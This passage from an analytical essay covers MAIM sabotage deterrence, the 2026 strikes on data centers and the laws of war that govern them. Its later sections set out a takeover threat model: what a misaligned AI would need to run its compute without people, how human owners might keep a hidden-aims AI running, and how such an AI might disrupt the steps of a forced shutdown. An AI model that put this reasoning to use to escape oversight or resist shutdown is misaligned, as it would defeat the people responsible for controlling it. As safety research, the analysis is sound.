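The escalation ladder is the best answer to these doubts. A state that starts with small, deniable sabotage can show its determination in stages, and MIRI grants that this may help rivals take it seriously. Some governments might also have less to lose. Russia cannot compete at the frontier of AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer preventive war if it had no other way to keep up. Delaney adds that attacks on US soil would seem less far-fetched if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

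### A loss large enough to matter

Deterrence also fails if the prize is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops a project, G what the state gains if the project succeeds, and L what it loses if sabotage stops it, both compared with never having tried. Racing is a bad bet when

p > G / (G + L).

To deter a state, sabotage has to work more than half the time if the state's possible gain equals its possible loss, and more than about 91% of the time if the gain is ten times the loss. Supporters of MAIM describe the gain as world dominance, which implies a very high threshold.

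The RAND analysts go further, arguing that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or suffers the sabotage. The attack therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, so L is close to zero and even a small chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that nobody would race regardless of the consequences if they expected steadily harsher responses.

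Their reply depends on making L larger, which means threatening more than the project itself. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, where the attacker's plan will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, where the attacker will suffer elsewhere even if the plan succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. MIRI concludes that MAIM begins as denial but would have to become punishment to work, which would greatly increase the danger of general war. MIRI also concedes that governments often avoid large gambles even when the odds are in their favor, which makes them easier for MAIM to deter.

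### One estimate of the odds

Delaney has put numbers on the forecast, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens. He breaks it into three steps.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

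The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his definitions, though, the attacks have already caused that delay at step 2, so the chance of a six-month delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The 25% is the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States then gives in.

The estimate also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States never races because it expects to be attacked, so China never has to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but gives no probability for it. The three probabilities are one analyst's judgment, and modest changes to them change the result a lot. If each step is 80% likely, the product is 51%, and if each is 50% likely, it is about 13%.

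### Other ways to keep the peace

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China replace the threat of sabotage with a public commitment not to attack each other's AI projects. Under this strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, each country would also watch the other closely, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

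This approach is nearly the reverse of MAIM, whose supporters want data centers to stay exposed. Which is safer depends on what one fears most. Resilience makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it does nothing to slow a country that is about to lose control of its AI, and it makes a data center harder for outsiders to shut down in an emergency. Mazarr admits that promises between governments that distrust each other are also weak.

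In a 2025 research agenda, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher treat sabotage as one of four possible futures. In the other three, countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI work, the United States runs a national project to get ahead, or governments mostly leave the companies alone. Barnett and Scher favor the joint halt. It partly resembles the later stages of MAIM, in which Hendrycks and Khoja hope threats will lead to agreements that states can verify and enforce.

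None of these threats would restrain an AI that had already escaped control. MAIM could at most stop a government from creating such an AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains that deterrence works on an adversary that weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, which an uncontrolled AI might not do. It recommends monitoring for such AIs and preparing specialized teams in advance.

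### What the strikes of 2026 add

In September 2025, War on the Rocks still referred to a "lack of precedent" for physical attacks on data centers, despite the 2022 strike in Kyiv. Six months later, American and Israeli forces hit data centers in Tehran. Those data centers had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

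The 2026 strikes showed that states are willing to bomb data centers during a war, but they provide much less evidence about MAIM. Every attacker was striking a country it was already fighting or that country's allies, and no nuclear power hit another's territory. The known motives were retaliation, disruption, and the sites' alleged support for enemy forces. No attacker claimed to be preventing superintelligence, and the AI hardware in the buildings consisted of a few thousand old chips.

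Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are the closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear power's leading AI project, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Russia reportedly responded with more conventional attacks, so hitting a nuclear power's data centers does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine had already been striking Russian refineries and air bases for years, and the loss did not threaten Russia's survival. A surprise attack on the most valuable AI project in the United States or China would be a far greater shock.

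The exchange is also a small, discouraging test of deterrence, since Ukraine answered Russia's strikes in kind and Russia kept attacking. Still, the strikes may have weakened one of the obstacles that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025, the general sense that firing missiles at data centers is unacceptable. If the United States and China went to war, their military planners would now have several precedents for such strikes.

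### Data centers in the laws of war

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and what it may target. The United Nations Charter forbids states from attacking each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. It allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments, including the United States, also claim a right to act against an imminent attack. Training an AI model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

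Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be proportionate self-defense. Governments may come to agree, but a peacetime missile strike on a rival's AI project would almost certainly be illegal under current international law. International law has no general ban on espionage, and the legality of covert sabotage that causes no physical damage is unsettled.

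Once a war has begun, a data center can be lawfully attacked only if it is a military objective. The two-part test that Kubo Mačák described comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The site must contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they broadly accept this definition as binding custom.

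UNN reports that experts connect the attacks on Amazon to its $1.2 billion contract to provide AI services to the Israeli government and army. Such a contract does not make all of a company's buildings legitimate targets. To justify the strikes, Iran would have to show that the sites it hit were used for military work or intended for it.

- A data center that runs an army's targeting software is a military objective, even if banks and hospitals use the same building. Lawyers call such a site dual-use.
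- A site that serves only civilians is protected.
- A campus that is training a model for possible military use later is the hard case. Intended future use counts, but a speculative advantage does not, and the advantage in MAIM is by nature a forecast.

The American military reads the test more broadly than most countries do, and includes things that sustain a war economically, such as oil that pays for an enemy's army. On that reading, an AI company whose income or products kept a war economy going might be a lawful target. If an enemy adopted the same reading, American data center campuses would be the most obvious examples.

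An attacker must also compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. Deaths and ruined buildings clearly count as harm, but lost data and interrupted services are more disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" that the rules on targeting protect. If they are right, an attacker could largely disregard the loss of files like those Amazon's customers lost in the Gulf, although it would still have to consider any deaths that would follow if a hospital's systems failed.

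The protocol restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military objectives close to them, if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. An AI campus beside a reactor might therefore have some legal protection that it would lack beside a gas plant.

The protocol also asks states to keep military objectives away from crowded areas when possible, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend this for the largest data centers. Bombing a remote campus with about 50 people on duty would put few civilians at risk, so if the campus were a military objective, an enemy could justify attacking it more easily than one in a city.

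## What an AI would need to run its compute without people

MAIM is a threat against governments, but the opponent could also be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers never intended. People could try to stop it by withholding the electricity, labor or spare parts that keep its compute running. How much the AI would have to control to withstand this depends on how long it had to hold out.

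### From days to decades

For the first few days, compute needs only power and cooling. Whoever controls the power supply and the pumps decides whether the chips run.

An unattended campus would probably run near full capacity for weeks or months, then stop for lack of fuel or repairs. It would have only about an 8% chance of lasting a year. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel, but someone would still have to repair the pumps.

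To run for years, the site needs replacement equipment. At a 4% annual failure rate, the reference campus loses about 23,000 accelerators a year. A gas turbine that runs continuously needs new parts in its hottest section roughly every three years. Transformers last for decades, but some fail early.

Chip factories matter last. Suppose that technicians, human or robotic, keep moving parts around so that every working chip stays in use. If a fraction f of the chips dies each year, the share left after t years is

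(1 − f)^t.

If 4% of the remaining chips fail each year, two thirds still work after ten years and 44% after twenty. Chips may fail faster as they age, which would make these figures too high. Even so, a large campus with power, cooling and repairs could probably keep computing for a decade after the last chip factory closed.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, set a stricter standard than survival without growth. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She writes that the AIs might at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and construct buildings and power plants, and they would need robots for all of this work.

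Far more people work on these later stages than inside the data centers. If the reference campus holds 3% of the world's AI compute and employs 250 people, all of the world's AI compute would need a little over 8,000 staff at the same ratio. Smaller sites employ more people per megawatt, so the true number is higher. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee did not dispute her guess. Cotra would like someone to map all of these jobs and track how the number changes.

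### Robots in data centers

Meta is testing robots on work its technicians do by hand. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, two robots with two arms each have been practicing cable work at a campus in Iowa since June 2025. A single robotic arm switches servers off and on again. Machines at an Ohio site remove and reinsert components, a common fix for a bad connection.

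The cable robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which large AI campuses use. Its inventory robots, which already work at several sites, sometimes get stuck on corners and cables. Their cameras see only shades of gray, so they cannot tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers have to carry some of these robots between buildings. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry has "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

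One Meta worker thought a working cable robot could do up to 80% of the work in some jobs. Data centers would then need fewer staff, but they would still need some, because even a task that takes a person five minutes a day requires someone who can reach the building that day.

Other companies are at a similar stage:

- Google has shown video of robots handling equipment in one of its data centers. According to Data Center Dynamics, it is particularly interested in using them for GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary ones.
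- AI companies are buying four-legged robots, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, to patrol their sites, as Fortune (2026) reports. These robots can find an intruder or a hot cable, but people have to deal with either.
- The toolmaker DeWalt tried out a robot that drills holes in floors, and a large cloud company used it in ten phases of data center construction, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026).

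Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* predicts that inspection rounds and temperature mapping will be the most reliable uses of robots in the near term. These tasks give human staff information but don't repair anything.

Owners can also change the building to suit the robot. In September 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank announced a server rack without cables, so that robots could install servers and swap faulty ones, as Robotics and Automation News reported. If servers slide into place and connect themselves, the robot doesn't need dexterous hands. SoftBank announced only a design and an aim, which is far short of showing that robotic repairs can keep a data hall running for a year. But changing the racks could be an easier way to automate server repair than building a robot as skilled as a technician. It would not help with a leaking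 pipe or a burnt-out transformer.

### General-purpose robots

The jobs outside the server hall are too varied to build a special machine for each one, so much of the argument is about humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Most of these robots cannot yet do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or publicity.

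Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become good enough to replace manual workers at the end of 2027, and that money is no obstacle. They think that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's global output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

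Output alone does not show how many robots would be at work, because robots also break. In a steady state,

working robots = robots built per year × service life in years.

| Humanoids built per year | Each lasts a week | Each lasts a year | Each lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (2025) | about 300 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 million | 58,000 | 3 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | 190,000 | 10 million | 50 million |

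If AI depends on tens of millions of workers and each robot replaces one worker, only the highest robot output combined with long-lasting robots would be enough. A robot that works day and night might replace two or three people, but that probably wouldn't make up for wearing out within a week. Lee therefore emphasizes durability and repair costs.

The robot factories need people as well. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They leave out robots building robots, which they expect to speed up production eventually, but only after people have deployed many capable robots.

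### Power plants, mines and chip factories

Utilities already run many solar parks, wind farms, hydroelectric dams and some gas turbines from distant control rooms. The American power company AES has a robot that lifts solar panels into place while a crew works beside it. Any power plant can produce power for a while with nobody there, but repairs are much less automated and often require opening up a machine that failed in an unexpected way.

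Mining shows how far automation can go when the task is narrow. Hundreds of driverless trucks haul ore in Australian iron mines, but people still supervise them remotely and mechanics still service them.

Chip factories move silicon wafers automatically from one machine to the next, but they still need staff to maintain the machines, which are some of the most complicated in existence. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

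Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, since chip production already limits the growth of AI. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn a lost skill by reading existing material, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Relearning would take time and working factories to experiment in, so an AI in a hurry could not rely on it.

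The table compares what the reference campus needs with the best automation by late 2026. The quantities assume an average draw of one gigawatt.

| Need | What the site uses | Who supplies it now | Best automation so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 24 gigawatt-hours a day | utilities, or a crew at an on-site plant | remote control of many power plants | repair of plants and lines |
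| Fuel, unless the plant is solar or nuclear | 4–6 million cubic meters of gas a day, or 6–7 million liters of diesel | pipeline companies, tanker drivers | remote control of pipelines | pipeline repair, driving and unloading tankers |
| Cooling | removal of a gigawatt of heat, with up to 36 million liters of water a day | cooling engineers, water utilities | automatic switching to spare pumps and chillers | leaks, worn parts and restarts by hand |
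| Server repair | about 63 dead chips a day | technicians, hardware vendors | supervised robot trials | speed, reliability, dense cabling |
| Guarding | about 50 guards for ten posts | security companies, police | patrol robots, sensors | stopping an intruder |
| Heavy electrical equipment | occasional transformers, switchgear and turbines | a few manufacturers with long queues | partly automated factories | skilled manual assembly, transport and installation |
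| New accelerators | about 115,000 a year if each lasts five years | chip designers, chip and memory factories | automatic wafer handling | maintenance and unwritten know-how |
| Materials and parts | thousands of different products | miners, refiners, shippers | driverless trucks in some mines | scattered tasks that each need somebody nearby |

Each row of the table shows some automation, but none shows a whole job done without people. The work that still needs people is mostly repairs. An AI that controlled only software could keep electricity flowing for a time but could not mend a broken cable.

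### Data centers in orbit

A data center in space would avoid some of these needs. In a suitable orbit the sun shines nearly all the time, so the site would need no fuel to generate power and hardly any batteries. No utility could cut off its power, and police could not enter it as they could a site on the ground.

Companies have big plans for computing in orbit, but their demonstrations so far have been small. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. A thousand satellites like Starcloud's would together carry less than 0.2% as many accelerators as the reference campus has.

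Scale is the first difficulty. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, and a surface radiates

heat per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴,

where ε is how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good one, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 57 °C, or 330 kelvins, a flat panel gives off about 1,200 watts per square meter, counting both sides. A gigawatt therefore requires at least 0.8 square kilometers of radiators. It also requires about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels that turn 30% of the sunlight into electricity. The International Space Station, by far the largest structure in orbit, generates less than a quarter of a megawatt. Thousands of separate satellites could share the load, but they would then need very fast links between them to train one model.

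Repair is an even bigger obstacle to independence. If 4% of the chips fail each year and one failed chip disables a server of eight, only about a fifth of the servers still work after five years without repairs. Every replacement for an orbital site has to arrive on a rocket that people build, fuel and launch. Such a site wouldn't need electricians at a substation, but it would depend more heavily on factories and launch crews.

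Users of a data center in orbit would still reach it through ground stations, which governments can close. Weapons can also reach orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test.

### How soon an AI could do without people

Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

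Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can heal, and a human body works for decades. He also points to Starship, a company whose small delivery robots seemed to work well when he visited six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough.

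Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to buy cheap specialized machines that do 95–99% of a job and to keep a person for the rest. Those remaining tasks are spread over the whole world, so if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at about the same time. She also thinks very capable AIs might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves, including partly biological ones. Lee accepts that this might be possible but thinks it could take decades.

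Both would change their minds on similar evidence, including how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and how much they cost to run and repair. The table of working robots suggests that service life is worth watching as closely as output. Lee's objections about reliability look strong for now, since even Meta, which has good reason to automate, still supervises robots that move cables. But AI has improved much faster than robot hardware, and if Cotra is right about the software, progress in data centers could be sudden.

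In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider how fast industry could grow once AI runs it. Both work at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. In the first of their three phases, AI directs human workers. Machines then build more machines without human labor, and finally manufacturers place individual atoms. They discuss an argument that the economy could double every week, and the natural resources that would limit this growth. The first phase matters most for human leverage, because output could rise a great deal while people still do all the physical work and could refuse to do it.

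An older forecast, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), was far more cautious. It listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. Its difficulty ratings are weak evidence about timing because they came from language models, which can only reflect what people had already written.

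### Whether an early takeover would defeat itself

Some people find this dependence reassuring. They argue that an AI that killed or drove away the people who run the power grid would lose its own power within months, so a capable AI would see that it had to wait. Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a version of this argument in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, gained control of the physical systems that pose the threat, could both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could carry on without human support. The Sociable, a technology news site, describes the last requirement as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers".

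Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everybody, or they would not survive. But she thinks AIs could take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Governments that rule by force have always depended on the labor of the people they rule.

In its reply to RAND, Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, argues that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so the AI would not need to hurry with the rest. The claim that people could not regain control is the weak part of this argument, at least for the early years, when a general strike by electricians would still stop the chips.

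In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if they cooperated against humanity. He grants that unplugging their servers would hinder them. They would need at least one place where their servers were safe, either because people could not attack it or because nobody knew what was going on there. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property would be enough.

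His argument rests on numbers. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. If each accelerator does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the reference campus could run nearly 6 million copies at once, and a single rack of 72 could run 720. Both figures are upper limits, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and each copy also needs memory. Still, a single protected campus could hold as many AI workers as a large country has scientists and engineers, if his estimate of the computing needed per copy is about right.

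A large digital workforce can design robots, but it cannot tighten a bolt. For Karnofsky's AIs to outlast their dependence, the protected compute has to survive longer than it takes to build the robots. If the number of robots doubles every d years, growing from N₀ to N takes

time = d × log₂(N / N₀).

Suppose the AIs start with a million useful robots and need 30 million. That is about five doublings, which would take five years at one doubling a year, or five weeks at one doubling a week, a rate that Davidson and MacAskill discuss. A campus that nobody maintains is unlikely to last even one year. At anything like today's industrial speeds, the AIs could not build enough robots in time on their own. They would need people to build the first million robots and to keep the power plants and pumps running.

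The two positions are therefore closer than they look. An AI's physical dependence on people seems a good reason to expect that it could not soon discard humanity, but a much weaker reason to expect people to use their power over it in time, since that depends on how many of them cooperate.

### People who would keep it running

An AI does not need its own power plant if people already run one for it. Owners have spent billions on its data centers, guards protect them, and electricians are well paid to repair them. Hospitals, banks and public services would strongly object if anyone switched the systems off. This protection already exists, and an AI with hidden aims could benefit from it as long as it did useful work. In Karnofsky's scenario, most AIs behave well for this reason while companies keep adding more of them.

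This kind of security could fail in several ways:

- The owner might decide that the AI was no longer profitable, and shut it down or replace it with a newer model.
- A government might order the shutdown. It would not need to prove that the AI was hostile, only to believe that the risk was too high.
- Staff or suppliers might refuse to work, though a walkout takes weeks to bite unless something breaks.
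- War, a financial crisis or an ordinary accident might cut the supplies without anyone intending to stop the AI.

An AI that depends on human goodwill cannot count on running at any particular site for years. Copies at other companies reduce the risk of losing its compute, but a new model would threaten every copy at once, because the companies would want to use their chips for it.

It is less clear what people would do if they knew the AI's aims. Most would surely stop helping an AI that they knew intended to kill or subdue them, but people usually learn of such aims through disputed evidence. Karnofsky expects that the scale of the threat could stay ambiguous even when AIs were openly gathering resources and seeking autonomy. A company might then conclude that the system was merely faulty and could be retrained, and that shutting it down would hand the market to a competitor.

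Let B be what an owner earns by keeping the AI running, H the harm that the AI would do to everyone if it turned out to be hostile, q the chance that it is, and s the share of that harm that falls on the owner. An owner who thinks only of itself shuts the AI down when

q × s × H > B.

The right test for the public as a whole leaves out s. Since s is tiny for any one company, some owners would keep a dangerous system running long after the public would want it stopped. Extinction is an exception, because an owner who expected to die would have no reason to discount the harm. Governments can correct this for the companies they control, but rival governments may each hope that the other shuts down first.

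A few owners who refused to shut down might be enough to preserve the AI. If the owners of 95% of the world's AI compute switched it off, the remaining 5% would still equal about one and two-thirds reference campuses. But the holdouts would have trouble staying in business, because they would need fuel, transformers and chips from suppliers who might refuse to sell, and their governments might seize the machines. A small group of helpers could probably keep existing compute running for a few years, but not replace it.

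An AI will need fewer human helpers as automation spreads. Cotra and Lee agree that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots replaced them, so the workers would not need to be experts. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full automation, but he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra can imagine thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions. Cotra worries about the point at which thousands or hundreds would be enough, because an AI could then find or coerce that many even if nearly everyone else opposed it.

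People could deliberately keep the number of workers needed high. Yamakawa notes that humanity might delay the independence of AI systems to preserve its bargaining power, and that this could damage relations between people and AIs. Companies, however, have an incentive to automate, since each job that robots take over saves wages.

### Holding out against a state

Suppose instead that an AI's aims were known, that a few sites still ran it, and that a government had decided to destroy them. The defenders would have to stop nearly every weapon. If each incoming weapon has an independent chance i of being stopped, the chance of stopping all n of them is

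iⁿ.

A defense that stops 90% of weapons has a 12% chance of stopping all twenty in an attack of twenty. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of a hundred, it would need to stop about 99.9% of weapons. Ukraine has not come near that rate in Kyiv, even with foreign help and years of practice. Major powers have far more than a hundred missiles, and they can attack again the next week.

Defense would also make the site depend more on outside supplies. Interceptors come from a handful of factories, and the site would have to replace each one it fired. Radars need spare parts, and the soldiers or robots that operate them need supplies. The pipeline, the power lines and the road would need protection along their whole length. A fortified campus under siege would therefore probably fail in the same way as the unattended one, but with more damage at the surface.

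An AI could instead try to deter an attack. Karnofsky compares this with relatively small countries that others hesitate to attack because they could do serious harm in return. But small countries also have citizens whom outsiders do not want to kill, and many rely on allies. A server campus with a few dozen staff has no such population, and it has no allies unless some government has taken its side. A government's backing is probably the most realistic form of protection, because a nuclear power that regarded the campus as its own could deter others without defending the building.

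An AI with enough reach might find it easier to take away people's ability to attack its data centers than to withstand attacks. A shutdown by force, like a data center, depends on several things all working. Somebody has to notice the danger, leaders have to agree on it, orders have to reach the armed forces, and the weapons have to work. If any of these steps fails, the site survives. An AI that disrupted one of them might have to succeed only once, whereas defending the site would mean succeeding against every attack for as long as the AI depended on it.

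The AI would have to disable all the states able to reach its sites, and do so at about the same time. This would still be very hard, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and built their forces to keep working when parts fail or communications break down. A failed attempt would remove any remaining doubt about the AI's aims, and the AI would lose the owners and staff who had protected it until then.

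Vermeer's team found that killing every human would be immensely challenging even for an AI that tried to, since people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Disarming governments would be easier than causing extinction, so his skepticism applies to it only in part. His fourth requirement applies in full for as long as robots cannot do the work. An attack that wrecked society would also wreck the power grid, the chip factories and the workforce that the AI still needed. If the attack left the workforce intact, millions of people could still refuse to work.
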